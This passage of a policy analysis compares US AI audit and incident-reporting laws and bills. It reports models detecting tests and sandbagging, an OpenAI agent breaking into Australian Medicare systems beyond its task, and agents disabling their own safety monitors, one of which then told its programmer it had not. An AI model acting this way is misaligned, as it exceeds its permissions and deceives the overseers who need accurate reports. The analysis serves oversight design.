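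A more promising method is to break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. For a biological attack, an assessor might estimate a 20% chance that a capable group tries to use the model, a 10% chance that the group then gets past the safeguards, and a 5% chance that it then causes a catastrophe it couldn't have caused without the model. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. If the true probability of each step is slightly more than double the estimate, the overall probability is 1%.

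Testing can improve some of these estimates. If the IVO's own testers got past the safeguards in an afternoon, the 10% estimate might rise to 90%, which would bring the total to 0.9%, and the model would fail. So an IVO can sometimes tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk when the difference comes from something it can test, such as a safeguard. Testing helps much less with estimating how many groups will try, which relies on intelligence reports and guesses about human behavior.

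The benefits are uncertain too. A developer's sales forecast is easy to obtain, but it doesn't measure what society gains, and models already on the market might provide much of that gain. The definition leaves open whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that existing models don't provide. If $35 billion of the $40 billion would be available without the new model, the break-even probability drops from 0.4% to 0.05%, and even the model with a 0.1% risk fails.

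### A flexible standard or an invitation to guess

King considers flexibility the bill's greatest virtue. Technical criteria that suit current models will become outdated, and regulators may eventually need to focus on how customers adapt a model rather than on the model itself. An IVO can change its tests within weeks, while Congress may take years to amend a statute. King traces the approach to "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which government sets the goal and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to reach it.

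One argument for weighing a model's benefits against its risks is that no frontier model is free of risk. A standard that allowed no risk would therefore ban them all, including models that could help to develop medicines or repair insecure software. American law already uses comparable standards elsewhere. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency considers a pesticide's economic, social and environmental costs and benefits when deciding whether its risks are unreasonable.

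A pesticide maker submits toxicity studies that other laboratories can repeat, and regulators have decades of experience with similar chemicals. An IVO judging the risk of a rare AI catastrophe would have far less evidence and experience to rely on. Regulatory markets also need a goal that the government can measure. If officials can't tell whether an IVO's clients are below 0.4%, they can't easily tell a good IVO from a lenient one, and developers would choose which one to use.

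*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much, with capability thresholds, which state what a model must not be able to do without extra precautions. Risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so the paper recommends that companies use them to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This is sensible, and the Under Secretary could adopt a similar compromise for IVOs through the bill's minimum requirements for assessments. The benefit-risk comparison would then guide the choice of tests, and an IVO wouldn't have to invent a probability for each model.

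An IVO that relies on a probability should at least have to state it in its report. The bill's list of report contents doesn't require an estimate of the benefits, the probability or the possible loss, so an IVO could simply state that mitigation is "acceptable". MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* invites AI companies that consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to quantify that belief so that others can criticize it. MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, predicts that such beliefs would hold up poorly, but the case for requiring estimates doesn't depend on sharing its view. The Under Secretary could require these estimates by rule, since the bill allows additions to the report.

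The bill requires safeguards adequate to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risk. Reading "ensure" strictly is another way to limit guesswork. An IVO that can't tell whether the probability is 0.1% or 1% should then fail the developer until stronger safeguards make the answer clear. This would give the developer a reason to produce better evidence, but nearly every advanced model might fail. On a looser reading, the IVO's best estimate is enough. Congress or the Under Secretary should choose between these readings before the first assessment.

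ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves companies to perform the cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a high-risk model, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. ARI is only partly right about the analysis, because an IVO would make its own judgment. But it is right that companies would make the release decision, because the bill doesn't require an IVO's report first. A model could be on sale for months before an IVO gave a verdict on it.

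### From a finding to a correction

Under the bill, once an IVO reports a weakness, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, to carry out the recommended corrections. The IVO then has another 7 days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report with a copy of its framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion.

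Suppose an IVO reports on May 1 that a model's filter against nerve agent requests fails when users write in Welsh. On May 15 the developer replies that it will retrain the filter by August. On May 22 the IVO writes that the retraining should work but that August is too late, and recommends blocking the topic in Welsh until then. The Under Secretary receives the whole exchange by May 31.

The developer has no deadline for the repair itself. It has to describe actions it "intends to take", and the model can stay on sale in the meantime unless the government issues an emergency order. The Under Secretary could later order an extra assessment to check that the developer had made the corrections.

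The bill also doesn't clearly require the developer to fix anything. It would fine a very large developer for refusing to hire an IVO, missing a deadline or misleading the Under Secretary, but its list of violations doesn't include inadequate safeguards. A developer could reply on day 14 that it disagrees and will do nothing. The IVO would call that response inadequate, and the government would have an accurate record of the problem by day 30, but nobody would have to fix it.

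The developer would still face other pressures to fix a weakness. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment within 30 days, and customers, insurers and people suing after an accident would all be interested in an unfixed weakness. The Under Secretary could also add the missing safeguard to the minimum requirements for every framework. The bill mentions rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but these are among the licensing rules and may well apply only to IVOs. If Congress wants adequacy findings to bind developers, it should make failure to correct a serious weakness a violation in itself.

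It is also odd that the IVO sends its opinion to the Under Secretary through the developer. A developer that altered the opinion would risk a fine, but requiring the IVO to send a copy directly to the Under Secretary would remove the temptation without any drawback.

Illinois has no correction cycle. The auditor can recommend ways to comply better, but the developer can ignore those recommendations until the next yearly audit. The attorney general can still sue over any underlying violation.

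#### When an earlier finding stops being true

An assessment can go out of date quickly. Someone may discover a new way around a safeguard, or a model may turn out to have an ability that the tests missed. The bill would require a supplemental report within seven days after an IVO determines, because of new information, new capabilities or material changes to a model, that:

- its earlier finding of acceptable mitigation is no longer valid;
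- the corrections it recommended would no longer be enough;
- something the developer told the Under Secretary in a post-assessment report is no longer accurate or is materially misleading.

The supplemental report must explain what changed, consider whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe and recommend further corrections. The timetable is shorter than after an ordinary assessment.

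| Step | Ordinary assessment | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary | Day 0 | Day 0, at most 7 days after the IVO's determination |
| Developer describes its corrections to the IVO | By day 14 | By day 7 |
| IVO gives its opinion on them | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer reports to the Under Secretary | By day 30 | By day 21 |

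If the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, without waiting for this exchange.

Supplemental reports are probably the most useful part of the scheme, because frontier models and the methods of attacking them change too quickly for yearly audits to keep up. But the seven-day deadline starts when the IVO makes a determination, not when it first hears of a problem. An IVO reluctant to upset a client could delay its determination about a new attack for two months without missing the deadline. Requiring IVOs to tell the Under Secretary when they open a serious inquiry would make such delays harder.

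### The two standards California dropped

For a while, SB 813 would have set up a California state commission to publish standards for both kinds of audit. In the June 2026 version, as described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a "minimum compliance standard" would have covered whether an AI system met the safety, efficacy, reliability and security requirements needed to comply with state law. An "advanced safety standard" would have covered whether the system substantially exceeded those requirements, followed emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable results.

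The criteria for the advanced standard included whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" to its purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the people it affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. They also covered the adequacy of the developer's safeguards and the need for monitoring after release. These criteria are in some ways as vague as the federal standard, but the commission would have turned them into published criteria for particular types of system. Outside experts could also have submitted their own standards for evaluation.

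The law that Newsom signed contains neither standard. Amendments of August 24 removed the two standards along with the commission. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed those amendments but still considered a state framework for IVOs premature. The enacted text, published by GovBuddy, defines only compliance audits.

California IVOs must have expertise in assessing risks, so a developer could also hire one to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, but the IVO would have to supply the standard. Each IVO would send the state a yearly summary of its standards and methods, so officials could see how much IVOs differ. A developer could still choose the IVO whose standard was easiest to meet and advertise the result as the work of a state-designated expert.

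### Accurate results from misleading tests

Both kinds of audit depend on tests, which can mislead even when staff run them properly and report the scores honestly. The virology test in OpenAI's o3 report, for example, may have been too easy. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which is a harder problem to fix.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They had models classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Both models and people did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on chats. Today's models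 are far more capable, so they can probably recognize tests at least as well.

A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently during it, but if it does, the published numbers can be badly wrong. Suppose a model tries to evade monitoring in 10% of real tasks but never does so when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. Testers would see evasion in 2% of their trials. A compliance auditor could check every log, confirm the 2% and certify the report, even though the model tries to evade monitoring five times as often when customers use it.

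Scientists call this a problem of validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users think it measures. None of the laws or bills compared here expressly requires an auditor to check validity. In Illinois, an auditor would have to consider it only if the developer had promised a validity check in its framework, such as comparing the model's behavior in obvious tests with its behavior in realistic ones. The auditor would then verify that the developer had kept the promise.

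Of the enacted laws, AB 1405 comes closest to a validity rule, by requiring registered auditors to explain any claim that their methods are reliable. But this applies only to the auditor's methods, and an auditor could have an excellent method for checking whether a company ran a test even if the test itself was poor.

The federal IVO's task comes closer to requiring a check of the tests themselves. An IVO could hardly judge whether safeguards are adequate without considering whether the tests behind them are valid, and it could lose its license if new technology made its own methods obsolete. But the bill leaves that check to the IVO's judgment and the Under Secretary's rules. Extra assessments ordered by the Under Secretary might not help either, since a second team that repeated a test the model could recognize might get the same falsely reassuring result.

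Anthropic's policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, takes a more direct approach, in which an outside evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report. The review would cover the report's analytical rigor and whether the evaluator disagrees with any of its key claims, especially about the overall level of risk. The evaluator wouldn't have to put a dollar value on the model's benefits or certify that the model was safe. It could write that nobody should rely on the 2% figure because it came from tests the model probably recognized as tests.

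## What auditors may see inside the company

An evaluator can show that a test result is misleading only by examining how the developer ran the test, which could mean reading transcripts, questioning staff or rerunning the model. The developer can refuse all of these unless the law gives the evaluator a right to them.

The Illinois Act gives auditors a right to documents. The FRONTIER Act bill would also give them access to people and computer systems. Their access clauses don't mention model weights, unreleased models or versions without safeguards, so an auditor who wants any of those would have to argue that the audit reasonably requires them.

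### The access clauses compared

The Illinois General Assembly entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. "Materials" surely covers policies, emails and test logs, but the word doesn't naturally describe a running model, and fits an employee slightly less well.

An auditor could argue for interviews because the audit report must assess how the company empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance, which is hard to judge from an organization chart. Accountants' standards also treat questioning staff as a normal way to gather evidence. But the law's plain wording would support a developer that refused.

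The bill, in the text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, avoids this dispute by giving compliance auditors "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information they reasonably need. Requiring "timely" access also helps prevent delays. Illinois sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that takes four months to hand over its test logs can delay the report by that long without clearly breaking a rule.

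An auditor's task limits what it can demand. If a company promises in its framework to test each model's hacking ability with refusals switched off, a compliance auditor needs the test records and perhaps a conversation with whoever ran the test. It can confirm that the company kept its promise without running the unrestricted model itself. A federal IVO has a much stronger claim to access that model, because it must judge whether the safeguards are adequate and can't tell how much they contribute without seeing the model with them off.

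The bill also applies the IVO's whole assessment to internal use, so it clearly covers an unreleased model that staff already use. A developer that denied an IVO access could owe up to $1 million a day.

No court has interpreted any of these clauses. The likeliest readings are:

| | Illinois audit | Compliance audit (FRONTIER Act bill) | Federal IVO (FRONTIER Act bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
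| Training and test logs | If necessary to check compliance | If necessary to check compliance | If necessary to judge adequacy |
| Staff interviews | Unclear | Yes, if necessary | Yes, if necessary |
| Running an unreleased model | Doubtful | Possible, but rarely necessary | Yes for models in internal use, probably for others |
| Running a version without safeguards | Doubtful | Possible, but rarely necessary | Strong claim |
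| Model weights | Very doubtful | Very rarely necessary | Arguable, if other access can't settle the question |

### What a developer may forbid

Illinois lets the developer impose security protocols on its auditor. The Act lists on-site review, confidentiality requirements, and restrictions on taking notes and on copying, retaining or removing materials, and it allows other protocols too. The bill has the same list for compliance audits. A developer could apparently require its auditor to work on a locked-down laptop and hand over any notes before leaving.

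Developers have good reason to be careful, because a small auditing firm that holds test records from three AI companies would be an attractive target for attackers, and probably an easier one than any of the companies. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a lot of credit. In May attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considers both incidents near-misses.

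Federal IVOs would face narrower restrictions. A very large developer's protocols would have to be "reasonable" and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". That standard would probably allow a rule that notes must stay on a company laptop, but not a ban on all notes.

The drafters may have gone too far, though, because this clause omits cybersecurity, public safety and national security, which are all grounds for restrictions on compliance auditors. The omission won't matter for weights, which are trade secrets, but it might matter for a document explaining how to make a pathogen more contagious, which is dangerous even if it has no commercial value. Congress could add the missing grounds and still require narrow tailoring.

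Tight security doesn't have to prevent a thorough audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a paper led by the auditing research institute AVERI, suggests lending auditors monitored company devices or showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team. It also calls for test environments where the developer can't watch the auditor's tests, since a company that sees the questions can train its next model to pass them. Neither Illinois nor the bill gives auditors this protection. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets the developer and the auditor keep their secrets from each other, but only on small systems that no customers use.

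### Findings that nobody can repeat

Some restrictions prevent anyone from checking the auditor's work. Suppose a company has 40,000 transcripts and claims that its model tries to evade monitoring in 2% of tasks. The auditor reads a random 1,000 transcripts on a company screen and counts 50 attempts, or 5%. The company allows no notes or copies, so the auditor leaves with that figure but no record of which transcripts were counted as attempts.

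The company then objects that 30 of the 50 were innocent mistakes, which would bring the rate back to 2%. Nobody can settle this, because nobody knows which transcripts the auditor counted or what it counted as an attempt. A second auditor could read a fresh sample, but if it also got 2%, it couldn't tell whether the first auditor had made errors or used a broader definition. If the company had since deleted the transcripts, the second auditor couldn't draw a sample at all.

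Illinois requires the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The state doesn't expressly require anyone to keep the evidence behind the report. Accountants' standards do require notes clear enough for an experienced outsider to follow the work. If those standards count as "generally accepted auditing standards" under the Act, a complete ban on notes would make a lawful audit impossible. An auditor should point this out before signing the contract.

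The bill has the same gap for compliance audits, but for IVO assessments it would require both the IVO and the developer to keep the report and its supporting materials for at least five years. This duty presumably overrides any protocol that forbids an IVO to keep materials. It would also make the Under Secretary's power to order a second assessment more useful, since the second team could start from the first team's evidence.

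There is a cheap solution for the Illinois audits. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. The auditor could leave with a 64-character hash of the 1,000 transcripts, a list of the 50 it counted and its definition of an attempt. The company would keep the files, and a later auditor could confirm that they were the same ones. (The hash wouldn't show whether the company had removed any transcripts before the first auditor arrived.)

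#### Saying what the auditor didn't see

A federal IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. An Illinois auditor has to describe what it reviewed, but not what it asked for and didn't get. It could write that it "reviewed summaries of the company's cyber tests" without mentioning that the company had refused to show it the transcripts.

Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it. Similarly, financial auditors who can't get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. An Illinois auditor could likewise decline to say that the developer "substantially complied". The Act doesn't forbid this, but the auditor would risk losing next year's contract.

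### What each kind of access can establish

The most basic form of access lets auditors send a model prompts and read its answers. One working cyberattack found this way is enough to prove that a model is dangerous, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model is safe. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, an auditor who tries 3,000 prompts has only about a 26% chance of finding one that does. In 2024 the computer scientist Stephen Casper and coauthors argued that this "black-box" access was not enough for rigorous audits. Casper later helped write the AVERI paper.

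An auditor can learn more from the numbers inside a model than from its answers alone. The most accessible of these numbers are logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor might have to generate thousands of answers to see it, but could find its probability from the logits with one calculation.

Activations, the intermediate numbers a model produces while processing a prompt, could help auditors evaluate models that can detect when they are being tested. An auditor could look for a pattern that appears when a model treats a task as a test, suppress that pattern and run the test again. If attempts to evade monitoring rise from zero to 10%, the original score was misleading. This only works if the auditor has found the right pattern, which can be hard to confirm.

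An auditor with access to the weights can retrain the model. A model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a short course of training on correct answers can sometimes reveal its real ability. The auditor can also calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat a safeguard, instead of guessing. None of this requires giving the auditor a copy of the weights, because the company can run the auditor's code on its own machines.

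Auditors can't tell what a company did with a model by examining the model, even if they have complete access to it. Evidence of an unreported test run, a skipped security review or a manager overruling the safety team is in the company's logs and its employees' memories.

Company records can also reveal models that the developer hasn't mentioned. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and its records account for 70% of what those chips could do in a year. The other 30% is about 3.8 × 10^26 operations, enough to train three models above the frontier threshold. The chips may have been idle or the bookkeeping sloppy, but an auditor should ask. An Illinois auditor has a reasonable argument for seeing these records, because the framework must apply to the developer's frontier models and the auditor needs a complete list of them.

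However, records aren't always true. In August 2026, after six unpaid days at OpenAI, METR published an investigation of an attack in which hundreds of AI agents took part. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An auditor who relied on such transcripts alone could reconstruct events that never happened, so it would need to compare them with other records, preferably ones the agents could not change.

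### AVERI's assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, logits, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
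| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sample; hidden models; skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and weights, any record or employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
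| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible. Cost shouldn't be much of an obstacle to level 2. For a company with revenue just above Illinois's $500 million threshold, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of annual revenue.

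The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels, because auditors are promised the documents of level 2 but not clearly even the queries of level 1. They might catch a company that published only its best results but never find out that its model can write a working cyberattack. A federal IVO would have enough access for level 2 and perhaps for much of level 3, but level 3 also requires someone other than the developer to pay, which the bill doesn't provide for.

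The levels also guard against judging a whole company by one part of it. An audit can correctly find that the company's main chatbot is well protected while staff use a more capable model with no filters. Its findings can also stop applying to the version customers use if the company relaxes a filter the week after the test. At level 2, auditors check that the version they tested matches the one customers use.

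Lower levels depend heavily on trusting the company. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. Such answers are some evidence, since a company takes a risk by giving false ones in writing, but they aren't verification.

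### Two METR reviews of Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took from March 6 to April 27. Anthropic gave METR's team an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

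The survey was Anthropic's main evidence. In it, 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given a higher answer, and Anthropic had followed up with each. Anthropic's correspondence with METR showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The published claim was therefore inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. The error is small, but a reader of the public report couldn't have found it.

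METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't rule out that Anthropic had pressed employees to change their answers, though it had no reason to think so. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An Illinois auditor in the same position could demand the survey and the messages, but might have no right to talk to the five employees.

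The second review went much deeper. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

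METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate but conveyed much more certainty than the company had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

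Anthropic volunteered for these reviews, so they are a better guide to what access can achieve than to what companies will normally allow. Google, Meta and OpenAI also volunteered in early 2026, joining Anthropic in an assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the four companies allowed more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.

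### Evidence that only the evaluator sees

Readers can't check METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same files might have reached a different estimate.

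Brundage and colleagues accept this kind of arrangement. They think many safety details should stay confidential and that the public can rely on experts who have seen them, as investors rely on financial auditors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because AI companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify and the field has no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. If experts have to rely on private judgment, others can't criticize their reasoning and develop better standards from it.

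Cotra's objection is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it was at Anthropic. A trustworthy auditor's word is enough to establish whether every release had a signed approval, but outsiders need to see at least some of the data to judge how fast AI is speeding up research.

A reviewer who can't publish the evidence may still be able to say whether the redactions matter. In its autumn assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. The terms were worse for the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could veto its publication, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously.

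Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that outside evaluators should be free to criticize a developer's redactions. Illinois doesn't give auditors that freedom. The developer redacts the audit report before publishing it and writes the justification, and its confidentiality rules may prevent the auditor from objecting in public. The bill has the same problem, although officials could review the redactions in an IVO's report. Either text could let the auditor add one sentence to the public version stating whether the redacted parts would change a reader's view of the conclusion.

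In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would, among other things, place evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic had already begun doing this voluntarily. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

The main advantage of working inside a company is that an evaluator learns what to ask for. An auditor who visits once a year can request only the records they know or guess to exist, while one who works in the building may hear informally about a test that went badly. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for a year may come to see things as the staff do. Rotating the evaluators would help.

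Voluntary access also lasts only as long as the company wants. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a harsh report, and its competitors don't have to offer anything similar. The bill comes closer than any of the other laws or bills to making such access permanent. It requires very large developers to give IVOs access for "ongoing monitoring," but it doesn't require an IVO to keep anyone on site.

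## What developers must report to regulators

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act bill require developers to send regulators some information without being asked, including reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that staff use in-house. They require this because government officials usually learn of an accident only when the company tells them, whereas an evaluator who works inside the company may hear about it the same day.

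### Deadlines for incident reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York, Illinois and the federal bill allow 72 hours. The duty applies to every frontier developer, including start-ups too small to need a framework.

When a deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. In Illinois and under the bill, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. City & State New York (2025) interprets California's law as starting the deadline only when an incident has definitely occurred. Suppose a company has good evidence that one of its agents disabled hospital equipment and injured patients, but takes three weeks to confirm it. Illinois would get a report within three days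 of the first evidence, while California might not get one for 36 days.

Governor Hochul had proposed the California rule for New York, but legislative leaders persuaded her to accept the stricter one. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred "or" reasonably believing that it has. A developer could argue that the "or" lets it wait for the determination. A court would probably reject that argument, because the belief nearly always comes first and the reasonable-belief clause would then be pointless.

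All four texts require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report goes to the police or, under the state laws, another suitable authority, which need not be the AI regulator.

Under the Illinois bill, a developer's first report would need to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer could amend the report later but wouldn't have to, so an inaccurate early account could stay on file. The Under Secretary could require more detail by regulation.

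Only California's reporting duty was in force during 2026. New York's begins on January 1, 2027. The Illinois section on incidents has no start date of its own, so it presumably applies once the Act takes effect, probably also on January 1, 2027.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All four texts list the same four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out of the company;
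- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The state laws count the first and third events only if they cause death or bodily injury. The text of the FRONTIER Act bill published by Rep. Trahan's office does not include that condition.

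| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the deadline | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Access to or theft of weights | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Always |
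| Loss of control | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Always |
| Recipient of the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Under Secretary |

The state laws mostly require developers to report harm that has already happened. Deception is the only event they may have to report before anyone is harmed.

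This also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. Suppose thieves steal a model that can help make nerve agents and announce an attack for the following week. Nobody has died yet, so under the state laws the theft isn't a critical safety incident and the developer has no duty to warn anyone. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but a reporting law shouldn't depend on that, and the bill would make the call mandatory.

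The bill would require companies to report too much. If an engineer opened a weights file without permission, the company would have to report it as unauthorized access within 72 hours. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control", which could mean anything from an agent that ignores an instruction to a model that copies itself to servers the company can't shut down. Cautious lawyers would report everything, and officials might overlook an important report among the trivial ones. Too many reports is probably still better than too few, because officials can't act on incidents they never hear about, and there are few enough frontier developers that they could skim the trivial reports. Congress could reduce the number of trivial reports by defining loss of control.

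### The Medicare portal breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching Australian health costs got into four government systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had found a way to make the server run its instructions without an account or password (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026), and it reached non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI says the agent saw only aggregate statistics and file names, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026). Neither side has found evidence that it saw personal medical records.

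OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after a different incident. It told Australia on September 10 by emailing a public inbox. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) describes officials as furious about the delay.

None of the state laws would have required a report of the breach. It injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage and involved no theft of model weights, and nothing published suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. The listed kinds of catastrophic incident include a cyberattack without human oversight, but only if it happens on a catastrophic scale.

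Under the bill, OpenAI's duty to report the incident would depend on whether it lost control of the model. OpenAI could argue that the agent was working on its assigned task and that staff could have stopped it at any time. The opposing argument seems stronger, because the agent broke into a foreign government's computers, which its task didn't require, and the company took two months to notice. If that counts as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of discovering it, about three weeks before it emailed Australia.

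That report would have gone to the US government, not the Australian government. None of the four texts requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident. Illinois officials may share reports with other state bodies and the federal government. New York officials may share them with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government.

No reporting deadline would have started during the first two months, because all the deadlines depend on what the developer knows. None of the texts sets a general duty to look for incidents, so a company that never checks its agents' logs will have less to report than a careful competitor. In August, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, which would reduce the advantage of not checking.

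### The agents that weakened their monitoring

Two OpenAI incidents in October test the deception clause. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on October 3 an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't.

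OpenAI published both cases on October 20. It had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior and couldn't tell whether they had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents.

The October 3 case probably falls outside the deception clause. The agent may have treated the instruction about chat messages as a reason to turn off the alerts, and nothing published suggests that it tried to mislead anyone.

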